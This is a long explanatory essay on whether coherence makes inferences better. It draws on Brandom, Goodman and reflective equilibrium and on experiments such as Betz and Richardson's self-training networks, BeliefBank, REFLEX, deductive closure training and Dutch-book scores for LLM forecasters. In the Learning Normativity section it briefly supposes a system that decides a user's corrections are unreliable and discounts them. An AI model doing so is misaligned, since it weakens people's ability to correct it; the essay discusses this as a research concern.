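If good inferences are the ones that people hold each other to, a shared prejudice might seem to count as good reasoning. Most people would once have inferred "this person is a man" from "this person is a surgeon" without hesitation. Brandom can reply that people who ask each other for reasons are able to correct such inferences. Anyone may ask what being a surgeon has to do with being a man, and those who make the inference are then obliged to give a reason, which they may find they don't have.

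This reply convincingly explains how communities improve, but it is less clear whether it explains what makes the correction right. If the community ignores the question or accepts a bad answer, Brandom has to say that its members were not *properly* holding one another to their commitments, and he then needs a further standard for what counts as doing so properly.

A language model may also be unable to take part in the practice at all. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) uses Brandom's theory to argue that current models cannot, because they undertake no commitments that anyone could hold them to. On this view, people decide whether a model's output is correct and bear responsibility for it, and the output's standing depends on whether people accept it.

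Some experiments suggest that models can report on their own internal states to a limited degree. Fenoglio accepts these findings but argues that a reliable report about oneself is not a commitment unless whoever makes it can be challenged and sanctioned for it. He acknowledges that no behaviour could satisfy this criterion, because it concerns a system's position in a social practice. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

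Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, are more sympathetic to the view that Brandom's theory fits language models. They point out that it explains meaning through relations between sentences, without first requiring words to represent the world or speakers to have private intentions. They also propose that truth, for a language model, is a kind of consensus. Part of their evidence is a common training method in which people rank a model's answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and the model is trained further to give answers the second network scores highly.

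The two papers disagree about how well the theory fits, but in both, the standard for a good inference is what people accept. On that view, a model that sorts its own inferences into good and bad is predicting whether people would accept them. It might do this accurately even if Fenoglio is right that it makes no commitments. But it could not avoid the errors of the people who trained it unless their practice already contained the reasons for correcting those errors.

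### Adjusting rules and judgements to each other

Nelson Goodman suggested in 1955 that people can test rules of inference and judgements about particular inferences against each other. They change a rule if it leads to a conclusion they cannot accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. For example, the rule "what has always happened will happen again" implies that a man who has woken up every morning of his life will never die, so most people would restrict the rule. By contrast, a gambler who has seen five heads in a row may judge that tails is now more likely, but he should probably give up that judgement if he also believes that earlier tosses do not affect later ones.

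This process continues until the rules and judgements fit together, a state that John Rawls later called *reflective equilibrium*. Goodman admitted that the process was circular, since the rules and judgements support each other, but he considered the circle virtuous. The process needs no final rule, because any rule or judgement can change.

Goodman did not specify how to decide which side should give way. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) offers a formal model. The procedure starts with a set of commitments, selects a theory that fits them, adjusts the commitments to fit the theory, and repeats these steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. The model favours theories that account for the commitments and cover a lot with few principles. It also favours commitments that stay close to the original ones, so that a thinker cannot reach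 agreement simply by changing the subject. These aims can conflict, so whoever uses the model has to decide how much weight each one gets, and those weights are another standard that someone could question.

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett raised an objection to Goodman in 1980. On reflection, a gambler might accept the rule that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads, along with every judgement that follows from it. His rules and judgements would be in equilibrium, but his reasoning would still be bad. The usual reply is that he has not reflected widely enough, and that considering probability theory and the records of past coin tosses would upset his equilibrium. This reply works for coins because the records are independent of his beliefs, but it is less reassuring for questions where no such records exist.

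### Networks that train on their own arguments

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tested whether a neural network could improve its beliefs by a similar process. They began by noting that language models often contradict themselves. One model they tried placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

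They suggest that such contradictions can arise even if no training text contains one. Suppose three authors rank Anna, Ben and Carl by height, and each author is perfectly consistent:

| Author's ranking, tallest first | Anna taller than Ben? | Ben taller than Carl? | Carl taller than Anna? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, Carl | yes | yes | no |
| Ben, Carl, Anna | no | yes | yes |
| Carl, Anna, Ben | yes | no | yes |
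| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The majority accepts all three statements, which cannot all be true. Philosophers call this a *discursive dilemma*. A network that learns each statement separately, from how often the texts affirm it, would end up with the same inconsistency.

To test this, Betz and Richardson invented a language with 200 names and two relations, which can be read as "taller than" and "shorter than". They simulated 120 small societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking and wrote texts that expressed it, often as short arguments such as "Anna is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Carl, so Anna is taller than Carl". In half of the societies, authors could compare only people who were fairly close together in their rankings, and readers had to infer the rest. Each society produced about 100,000 texts, and the researchers trained a new network on each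 collection. To measure the network's confidence in a statement, they hid the relation and recorded the probability the network assigned to "taller than".

The networks' confidence closely matched the share of authors who agreed with a statement, provided that most authors had expressed a view on it. The networks also inherited the societies' contradictions. Some violated up to one in five of the tested constraints of the form "if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Anna is taller than Carl". Networks tended to violate more of these constraints when their authors' combined votes also violated more (correlation 0.54).

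The researchers then let each network train on its own writing for 600 steps. At each step, they gave it 200 prompts made from statements it strongly believed, and it continued them. A program removed badly formed sentences and kept the texts the network had scored highest, and the network then trained on what remained. Nothing outside the network checked whether its arguments were valid.

This greatly reduced the contradictions. In societies of 15 authors with diverse opinions and limited comparisons, for example, violations fell from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. The changes also became smaller over time, suggesting that the networks were settling into a stable set of beliefs.

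Betz and Richardson attribute the improvement to the networks' tendency to draw conclusions. Suppose a network has high confidence that Anna is taller than Ben and that Ben is taller than Carl, but low confidence that Anna is taller than Carl. Given the first two statements, it will tend to write the third, because its training texts contain many arguments of that form. Training on what it wrote then raises its confidence in the third statement. The researchers did find that the networks sometimes wrote sentences they had previously rated as unlikely, and that they did so less often as training went on.

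The comparison with Goodman is only partly right. In his procedure, rules and judgements can both change. In this experiment, the network corrected its beliefs using its habit of drawing conclusions, and the researchers did not test whether it could detect faults in that habit. If the training texts had argued from "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Anna is taller than Carl" to "Ben is taller than Carl", the same process would presumably have spread the bad inference through the network's beliefs. The experiment therefore shows that a network can repair its beliefs using good inferences, but not that it can detect bad ones.

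The measure of contradiction is also strict. It counts a violation whenever three statements cannot all be true and the network's two lowest confidences in them add up to more than 1. In the table above, two of the three authors support each statement. Two-thirds confidence in each statement would therefore count as a violation, even though it would be reasonable for someone who thought each author equally likely to be right. Some of the improvement may have come from networks becoming more certain about questions on which their uncertainty had been reasonable.

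The experiment also did not test whether the final beliefs were true. The rankings were random, and Betz and Richardson acknowledge that there was no fact about who was really taller. They call the new beliefs "epistemically superior", but the improvement they measured was mainly in how well the beliefs agreed with one another.

In a follow-up study, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson trained 60 networks in the same language and put each through four runs of self-training. They also checked whether the networks' confidence followed the rules of probability, and found that self-training substantially reduced violations of several of these rules.

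They then gave the networks a new statement that contradicted something all of the authors had agreed on. If everyone had said that Anna was taller than Ben, the new statement might be that Ben was taller. A network that accepted this would have to reconsider many other comparisons. Networks that continued to train on their own writing came to believe the new statement and adjusted their other beliefs without becoming much less consistent. Networks that trained only on the new statement also came to believe it, but their other beliefs became much less consistent. The same happened to networks that trained on the new statement together with a record of their old beliefs, and their measures of inconsistency more than quadrupled. Writing out the consequences of a belief therefore seems to be what let the networks accept the new statement and remain mostly as consistent as before.

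The study also measured roughly how strong the networks' inferential links were. If some premises entail a conclusion, a network that assumes the premises should be almost certain of the conclusion. The networks were often less certain than that, and self-training did not strengthen the links on average. The problem was worst when a network already strongly disbelieved the conclusion. Betz and Richardson point out that assuming the premises nearly always raised confidence in the conclusion, so the links had some effect. Still, a network that discounts a valid inference because it already disbelieves the conclusion is poorly placed to learn from its own reasoning.

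Similar networks also responded very differently to similar news, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They caution that the training language was extremely simple and that networks trained on English might behave differently.

### No final standard

AI safety researcher Abram Demski proposes giving up the search for an unquestionable standard. His research agenda, *Learning Normativity*, is about how a system could learn correct behaviour when every source of information about correctness may be mistaken. A reviewer named Jérémy summarises and assesses the agenda on the Alignment Forum, with the approval of his colleagues Adam Shimi and Joe Collman.

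Demski's main example is how people learn a language. Nobody can list all the rules of English, and the rules people know have exceptions. Children hear many mistakes, and adults correct children only occasionally and sometimes wrongly. Yet most children become fluent and can then recognise mistakes in their own teachers' speech. They have learned something about correct usage that none of their sources stated perfectly.

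Machine learning usually trains a system to minimise a fixed *loss function*, a formula that scores how wrong each output is. Demski assumes that no such formula is perfect. Learning the formula from human feedback doesn't fully solve this, because feedback is unreliable too and a formula for interpreting it may also be wrong. He wants the system to be able to learn at all of these levels. After enough experience, for example, it might conclude that a whole type of feedback is untrustworthy and reconsider what it had learned from it.

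He also wants people to be able to give feedback on how a system reached an answer. The schoolchild who strikes out the sixes in 16/64 gets the right answer, so feedback on the answer would reward the method, but feedback on the process could reject it straight away. Ideally, the system would then learn to distrust similar tricks, such as striking out the nines in 19/95, which also happens to give the right answer.

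Demski wants a single learner that can accept feedback about all of its own reasoning, including the reasoning it uses to interpret feedback. If a separate supervisor judged the rest of the system instead, nothing would judge the supervisor's own reasoning, which may also be bad. Adding another supervisor would leave that one unjudged. The single learner would have to carry lessons over from one level of reasoning to another, because people cannot give separate instructions for infinitely many levels.

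Demski sketched one design for such a learner, using *quantilizers*. A quantilizer ranks its options with a scoring rule but then picks at random from the better ones, because the option with the highest score may be one where the scoring rule has gone wrong. In Demski's design, quantilizers also choose the scoring rules for other quantilizers, until further rounds make no difference. According to Jérémy, the design does not meet the agenda's own requirements. It fixes the effect of each piece of feedback when the feedback arrives, so a system that later learned to interpret people better could not reinterpret what they had told it. The design may also leave some of the system's reasoning closed to feedback.

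A more general objection is that a system that can reinterpret feedback may do so badly. Suppose a user tells the system to stop inferring "this person is a man" from "this person is a surgeon". The system might conclude that the user dislikes hearing about surgeons, or that this user's feedback is unreliable and should count for less. Either conclusion would leave the bad inference in place, and the second would also make the user's next correction less effective.

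A defender of the agenda can reply that fixing the interpretation in advance is also dangerous, because the programmers may choose a bad one and the system could never recover. The hope is that a system that starts out interpreting people reasonably well will use their corrections to interpret them better, so that small errors shrink instead of growing. This depends on how good the starting point is, and nobody has shown how good it needs to be. People may also be worse at judging methods of interpretation than at judging ordinary examples, which would make their feedback weakest at the levels where errors do the most damage.

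Jérémy also questions the example of language, because he doubts that there is a single standard of correct usage for a system to approach. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and the norms of fiction vary with the genre and the reader. A system could learn different norms for different settings, which limits the problem for the agenda, but disagreement would still be harder to interpret. When two people correct the same inference in opposite ways, one of them may be wrong, or they may be applying different but legitimate standards.

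He also argues that a system that examines itself will depend heavily on its initial assumptions, and that such systems may not all reach the same conclusions. Two systems could each examine their own reasoning carefully, approve of it, and still disagree about whether an inference is good. Further self-examination might only make each more confident.

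## How do programs build such a web and discard what does not fit?

Programs discarded their own rules long before language models existed. In the late 1980s, Steven Minton built the learning part of PRODIGY, a program for planning problems such as stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY identified bad rules only by measuring time, a much simpler standard than coherence or the approval of a community.

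### Rules that cost more than they save

PRODIGY looked for a plan by trying one step after another and backing up when it got stuck. When a choice failed, it used its description of the problem to prove that the choice had to fail, and turned the proof into a rule for rejecting similar choices. Such a rule saves time when it prevents a useless search, but the program also spends time checking whether the rule applies, even when it doesn't. *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) states that the rules must save more time in total than the program spends testing them. Meeting this condition became known as the utility problem.

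Suppose a rule takes 2 milliseconds to check and the program checks it 100 times. If the rule applies in five cases and saves 30 milliseconds in each, the checks take 200 milliseconds and the rule saves only 150. PRODIGY would discard the rule even though it is correct.

According to Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Minton's book on the system, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules it solved problems two to three times as fast, almost as fast as with rules that people had written for it. Every rule followed logically from the program's description of the problem, so if that description was right, the discarded rules were also correct and were bad only because using them wasted time.

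PRODIGY could check for this kind of bad rule against an external measure, search time, which its own judgments could not change. It could still judge the wrong rule to be bad. Zito-Wolf points out that the program may credit a useless rule with some of the time that a good rule saved, and so misjudge both.

Measuring time doesn't help a program reject a link such as "bird excludes animal", which is quick to check and might even shorten a search. To discard that link, the program has to compare it with other claims the system accepts. If the system is a language model, somebody first has to extract those claims from the network in a form a program can compare.

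### Constraints gathered by hand

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) did this with Macaw, a question-answering model that they left unchanged. They asked it yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and stored each answer as a statement marked true or false, with a strength between 0 and 1. For example, "a poodle is a dog" could be stored as true with a strength of 0.9. In this line of research, a model "believes" a statement if it answers questions accordingly.

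The researchers supplied the links between the statements as 2,612 constraints, which they collected mostly from a database of everyday facts and filtered by hand. Some were implications, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", and others were exclusions, such as "if X is a dog, then X is not a bird". A program called a solver then looked for the set of true and false labels with the lowest total penalty. Changing one of the model's answers added a penalty roughly equal to the strength of that answer, and violating a constraint added a penalty equal to the weight of that constraint. Computer scientists call this type of problem *weighted MaxSAT*, short for maximum satisfiability.

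For example, Macaw had answered that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate, which one of the exclusions forbids. Macaw had also answered that a pine is a tree, so rejecting "a pine is a plant" would have violated several other constraints. The solver therefore rejected "a pine is a vertebrate". Sparrows and owls count against "bird excludes animal" in the same way.

The method can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. The constraints included weak backward ones, which treated having a tail as evidence of being a dog, a cat or another animal with a tail. Enough of these weak constraints together outweighed a strong one, and the solver marked "a rat is a cat" as true.

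Overall, consistency rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. Consistency here is the share of constraints whose conclusion the system accepts, among those whose condition it accepts. Accuracy, measured by F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. F1 rewards a system for accepting true statements and penalises it for accepting false ones. A second method gave Macaw related earlier answers before each question. For instance, Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but answered that they do not when given the statement that swallows are not fish. This method alone raised F1 to 79.5, and the two methods together raised it to 86.6.

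The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Kassner and colleagues labelled only some of the test statements by hand, and derived the other labels from the same implications and exclusions that the solver enforces. A system that obeys those constraints will tend to match the labels, including any that are wrong. The constraints also included many exclusions, which help correct a model that accepts too many statements, as Macaw did. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true, and the false ones included "a poodle is a bathroom".

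BeliefBank also had no way to evaluate its constraints. Its designers assumed, like the researchers who built training data from WordNet, that nouns directly under the same heading exclude each other, but a dog can be both a pug and a puppy. The solver could violate such a constraint for one animal if the penalty was low enough, but the constraint still applied to the next animal.

### Links from the models themselves

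Gathering constraints by hand is slow, and in 2022 two groups found ways to avoid it. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues presented one of these, a system called ConCoRD, in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022). ConCoRD gets its links from a second network, trained for natural language inference, which compares the first model's possible answers to related questions. A solver then picks the answers that fit together best. The quality of the links depends on the second network, and the best choice of network varied from one subject to another for reasons Mitchell and colleagues could not identify.

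The other method, maieutic prompting, is named after Socrates's way of drawing out what people think. In *Maieutic Prompting* (2022), Jung, Qin and colleagues have the model explain why an answer might be true and why it might be false, then explain those explanations, and so on. A solver again chooses the most consistent set of statements from the resulting tree. The method beat ordinary prompting on three sets of questions about common sense and facts. But it assumes that each explanation supports what it is meant to explain. A model may give "because spiders are rodents" as an explanation without agreeing, when asked, that this would be a reason if true.

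### REFLEX

*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, which queries the model about both the statements and the links in its web, called a *belief graph*. REFLEX is the closest of these systems to Richter's proposal, because the model supplies the web and rates every part of it, and those ratings can lead the system to discard a link.

One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what happens when you heat ice. The wrong answers are that its chemical make-up changes and that it gets even colder. The right one is that it will leave a puddle. REFLEX proceeds as follows:

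1. It turns each answer into a statement, such as "heating ice will leave a puddle".
2. It asks the model for premises that together would entail the statement. Here the model offers "heating ice will cause the ice to melt" and "melting ice will result in a puddle".
3. It asks the model, in separate questions, whether each premise is true and whether the premises imply the conclusion. Each reply comes with a confidence.
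4. It adds the negation of every statement, here "heating ice will not leave a puddle", and a rule that exactly one of the two should be true.
5. It repeats the process for each premise and each negation, down to a fixed depth.
6. It requires at least one of the answers to be true, and adds a weaker rule against accepting more than one.

The finished graph has over 350 nodes for an average question. A solver then finds the combination of changed verdicts and broken rules with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for changing the model's verdict on a statement is the confidence of that verdict, and the penalty for breaking a rule is the confidence of that rule. REFLEX discards every rule that the new verdicts still break, so the remaining rules and verdicts contain no contradictions.

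In the ice example, the model accepted both premises and that they imply the conclusion, but rejected the conclusion. The solver reversed that rejection because doing so carried the lowest penalty, which gave the right answer.

### The cheapest repair

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a single rule. Suppose a model accepts "whales are mammals" with confidence 0.9 and "all mammals breathe air" with confidence 0.6. It accepts with confidence 0.8 that these two imply "whales breathe air", but rejects that conclusion with confidence 0.7. These four verdicts cannot all stay. Changing any one of them restores consistency, at the cost shown in the second column:

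| Change | Cost | Cost if the model is surer about mammals | Cost if the model is less sure of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject "whales are mammals" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reject "all mammals breathe air" | **0.6** | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Accept "whales breathe air" | 0.7 | **0.7** | 0.7 |
| Discard the rule | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.5** |

With the original numbers, the system gives up the true belief that all mammals breathe air and continues to deny that whales do. If its confidence in the belief about mammals were 0.85, it would instead correct its mistake about whales. If its confidence in the rule were 0.5, it would throw out the rule, although the inference is formally valid. Only the system's confidences differ across the three cases, not the facts about whales.

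A larger graph can help because it might include premises for "all mammals breathe air", such as "all mammals have lungs". If the model is confident of those premises, dropping the belief would break another rule and so carry a larger penalty.

But adding statements doesn't always add evidence, because the model may repeat a mistake in other words and the solver then counts it twice. Suppose the model's confidence about mammals is higher, as in the third column, and REFLEX also tests the negation, "whales do not breathe air", which the model accepts with confidence 0.7. Accepting that whales breathe air now carries a penalty of 0.7 for changing that verdict and another 0.7 for changing the verdict on the negation. The solver could also leave the two statements in conflict, which carries its own penalty. Unless that penalty is very small, discarding the rule, at 0.8, becomes the repair with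 the smallest penalty.

The method therefore depends on the model being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In REFLEX, the model's raw confidences clustered near 0 and 1, so the researchers rescaled them. The rescaling was among nine settings they tuned on a separate portion of one of their question collections.

### What REFLEX achieved

The researchers tested REFLEX on three sets of 339, 500 and 784 multiple-choice questions. The model was Entailer, which has 11 billion weights and specialises in producing and judging explanations of this kind. They measured consistency much as in BeliefBank, by taking the rules whose premises the system accepts and calculating the share whose conclusions it also accepts.

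| Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The large improvement in consistency is expected, since the solver is designed to avoid breaking rules. Accuracy hardly changed, with about two more correct answers in the first collection, five more in the second and two fewer in the third. Removing a contradiction doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because a system can do it by dropping the true statement as easily as the false one.

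About 4% of the applicable rules remained broken after the repair, and REFLEX discards them. Kassner and colleagues show one case in which the discarded rule was bad, but their two measures don't show how often discarded rules were bad.

They also removed each type of rule in turn and tested the system on a separate set of EntailmentBank questions. With all the rules, consistency was 96.1%. It fell to 90.4% without the rules linking statements to their negations, and to 93.8% without the rules leading from premises to conclusions. So the rules against accepting both a statement and its negation contributed more to consistency than the web of material inferences did.

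The researchers then examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked a rule that REFLEX needed. One question was which organ a human cannot survive losing: the liver, a lung or a kidney. REFLEX chose the lung because nothing in the graph recorded that people have two lungs and can live with one.

In another 30% or so, the model had high confidence in a false statement. For example, it correctly rated as false the claim that river deltas can always provide freshwater. But it gave high confidence to the claims that a river delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a water reservoir can always provide freshwater. The solver resolved the conflict by changing the model's correct rating of the claim about deltas to an incorrect one.

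Bad rules that survived accounted for only about 10% of the errors. In one, the model inferred that spiders catch their prey with trickery from the premises that some animals do so and that a spider is an animal. The conclusion may be true of many spiders, but the same rule would show that spiders have feathers. The solver will discard a rule like this only if the rule clashes with something the model is surer of, and here the model accepted everything involved. (The remaining errors came mostly from ambiguous statements and from questions with more than one defensible answer.)

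In Elenchus, a human expert could have contested the spider inference. REFLEX has no such expert. It also leaves the model itself unchanged, so if a user asks about whales again without the graph, the model will give its old answer.

### Writing the repair back

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for putting the repair into the network's weights. The method starts with a statement, which the model may have written itself. The model then writes other statements that follow from it or contradict it, and estimates how likely each one is to be true. A program picks the most probable set of true-or-false labels that is consistent with all these links, and the researchers train the model on the result.

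Suppose the model generates "Meiji was the last emperor of Japan" and gives it a probability of 0.6. From this it derives "Japan has had no emperor since Meiji", with a probability of 0.2. It also generates a contradicting statement, "Hirohito reigned after Meiji", with a probability of 0.7. If the first statement is true, the second must be true and the third false, and the probability of that combination is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036. If the first is false, the other two can take their more likely values, false and true, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224. The program therefore marks the original statement as false, even though the model gave it a probability of 0.6.

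The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, using a collection of true and false claims called CREAK. Training used no outside labels, and accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.5%. When they left out the step that selects a consistent set, accuracy reached only 77.5%. But training on just the initial statements that the model rated as likely gave 80.0%. These figures also varied by several points between runs, so the links may account for only part of the gain.

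The model also contradicted itself less after training. CREAK includes 250 pairs of similar claims, only one of which is true, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The trained model accepted both claims in 19.2% of the pairs, down from 34.4%, and judged both correctly in 49.6%, up from 36.8%.

The calculation about Meiji can change the verdict on any statement, but it treats the links as certain. To remove bad links, Akyürek and colleagues added an optional check in which the model reassesses whether one statement in each pair follows from the other or contradicts it. In the experiment without labels, this check discarded nearly half of the generated statements and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 83.7%.

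The check mattered more in another experiment, where the model saw the test claims without their labels and first wrote claims related to them. Training on the related claims alone gave 84.5% accuracy. Adding their implications and contradictions without the check lowered accuracy to 80.3%, while adding them with the check raised it to 85.5%. The discarded links seem to have been bad on the whole, since discarding them improved accuracy by about five points. Few other results of this kind bear on the discarding itself.

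The same method can teach a model something new. The researchers fix the new statement as true, so the model relies on an outside source for its truth and has to work out only the consequences. A model that learns that Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence, for example, often still can't say who Karen Lawrence's child is. After ordinary training on such facts, 2.2% of answers to the reversed questions were correct. Training on the consequences as well raised this to 48.3%. On a similar test with descriptions of people, accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 10.7%. The method also followed the consequences for only one step, but a false belief may cause errors several steps away.

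### Training on rules from outside

*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) builds the constraints into training with a penalty called the *semantic loss*. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's answers satisfy a rule, calculated as if the answers were independent. It is zero when the rule is certain to hold and rises as the probability falls.

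A model might give a probability of 0.9 to "an albatross is a bird" and 0.4 to "an albatross can fly". The rule "if an albatross is a bird, then an albatross can fly" fails only if the first statement is true and the second false, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the rule holds with a probability of 0.46. Raising the second probability to 0.8 would increase this to 0.82, but so would lowering the first to 0.3, even though an albatross is a bird. The researchers therefore also supply facts, and one version of the penalty requires the first statement to have its known truth value.

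They took facts and rules from BeliefBank and again trained Llama-2-7B. They scored it on six measures of factual accuracy and consistency, each from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.41 to 0.80 when training combined implications with negations. Llama-2-70B without this training scored 0.55. In a separate comparison using Macaw, training this way produced a model that satisfied 99% of the applicable implications, compared with 91% for ConCoRD. The model needed no solver after training.

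Repairing one kind of inconsistency can make another worse. A version of Llama-2-7B trained only on implications scored 0.98 for factual accuracy and 0.99 for agreement with its own implications. But it gave different answers to a statement and its negation only 1% of the time, down from 34% before training. For example, it gave the same answer to "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird". Training on both implication and negation rules raised the rate of different answers to 82%.

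The training may also weaken the model's general ability. Calanzone and colleagues report that the training did not harm fluency, but a standard measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text rose from 52.3 to 62.2. Training on the facts in the usual way raised it to 116.9.

With this method, the model cannot reject a rule. The researchers assume the rules are correct and acknowledge that incorrect ones could damage the model's consistency and fluency. If someone included the rule "bird excludes animal", training would push the model towards obeying it, whereas a REFLEX-style solver could have discarded it.

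### What has changed since

These experiments used models that are small and old by 2026 standards, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. A recent model would probably not accept that a poodle is a bathroom. Its designers expected REFLEX to work with larger models too, but they tested it only on Entailer. With a model of any size, a solver that minimises the total penalty will still tend to keep a wrong answer if the model gave it high confidence.

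Language models can now write formal constraints of the kind that BeliefBank's designers gathered by hand. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested this on 18 tasks, including sudoku, and used the resulting formulas to train other networks with the semantic loss. The benefit was small. Even where the formula was equivalent to the correct one, average performance changed by at most 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1, although those networks had often broken the rules before. The exception was sudoku, where performance rose by 0.11 to 0.15, probably because its rules exclude so many combinations.

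Choosing the right repair remains difficult, and database researchers face the same problem when entries in a network of records break its rules. *A Formal Diagnostic Framework for Graph Repair Systems* (2025) compares a solver, a trained network and language models on this task. The solver lists repairs that make the fewest changes. Several may tie, for example when a missing link could lead to either of two people already in the database. Only two-thirds of the solver's lists contained the correct repair.

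At a 2025 workshop, the database researcher Angela Bonifati concluded that language models were not yet ready to repair graphs unsupervised, although they can make some use of what the records mean. In the extensive comparison she reported on, the models often answered too readily, failed to decide or made things up, according to the *LLM+Graph@VLDB'2025 Workshop Summary* (2026). She recommended systems in which a person helps to choose the repair.

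## Does greater coherence make inferences more likely to be right?

REFLEX made its model's answers far more consistent but hardly more accurate. The solver may be the reason accuracy barely improved, so the result doesn't settle whether coherence is a sign of truth. Testing this requires a measure of coherence that doesn't depend on knowing which answers are true. Betting provides such a measure for systems that state probabilities.

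### Betting against a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. Treat each probability as the price in dollars of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A gambler sells the forecaster one ticket of each kind, for $1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the gambler hands over $1 and keeps 20 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

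Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that, for a finite collection of events, a Dutch book exists exactly when the stated probabilities are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution could produce them all. The gambler needs to know only how the events are logically related, not how they will turn out. Inferential links supply such relations. If "turtle" entails "animal", a forecaster who gives "turtle" a higher probability than "animal" is open to a Dutch book.

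In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) turn the theorem into a score, the largest profit a gambler can guarantee per unit staked. The stake is the amount a ticket pays, so the two rain tickets have a total stake of $2 and the score is 0.10. In general, a stake *b* on an event with stated probability *p* earns *b*(1 − *p*) if the event happens and loses *bp* if it doesn't. A negative stake is a bet against the event. A computer searches for the stakes that maximize the gambler's profit in the worst possible outcome, with the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most 1.

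One of their examples concerns a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent daily returns. A model gave these probabilities in separate sessions:

| Event | Stated probability | Gambler's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | buy a third of a ticket |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | buy a third of a ticket |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | sell a third of a ticket |

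The first two events make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The gambler buys tickets on the first two events for a total of 0.2611 and sells a ticket on the third for 0.2722. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the gambler collects 1/3 on one of the bought tickets and pays out 1/3 on the sold one. Otherwise no ticket pays. The gambler keeps about 0.011 either way.

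The score also measures how far the forecast is from being coherent. To remove the Dutch book, the model would have to change at least one of its probabilities by about 0.011. Raising the first two and lowering the third by that amount would be enough.

### Fifteen language models as forecasters

Andrews and Sarkar gave fifteen language models the previous 60 daily returns of a stock and asked about the next day's return. They used 100 stock-days, each pairing a stock with a date in late 2025. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which gives 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as the return falling in the lowest range or not falling in it. They asked each question in a fresh session, as if it came from a different user.

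The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days. The researchers could also compute the score for events that nobody can check yet. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single trading day two, five or ten years away, the guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008.

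The researchers added notes to the question that should not affect a forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and most of them made the same model significantly less coherent. The most harmful were a user's uninformed hunch that the probability was around 70% and an expression of optimism about the stock. Some notes increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Asking about all 14 events in one session removed almost all of the incoherence, so the model can produce coherent probabilities when it sees the related questions together.

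The researchers also measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

### Would making a model more coherent make it more accurate?

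The correlation is across different models, and better training may improve both coherence and forecasting without either causing the other. Some of the models may also have been trained on data from late 2025. A model that had memorized how the stocks moved would be both accurate and coherent, which would strengthen the correlation.

One argument that coherence improves accuracy is that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set gets a better total Brier score whatever happens. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36 whether or not it rains, for a total of 0.52. Changing both probabilities to 0.5 reduces the total to 0.50.

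But the guaranteed gain can be tiny. In the stock example, the smallest repair lowers the average squared error by about 0.0001, while the average Brier scores of the fifteen models ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The guarantee also applies only to the questions as a group. A repair that lowers the probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.5 makes that forecast worse if it rains.

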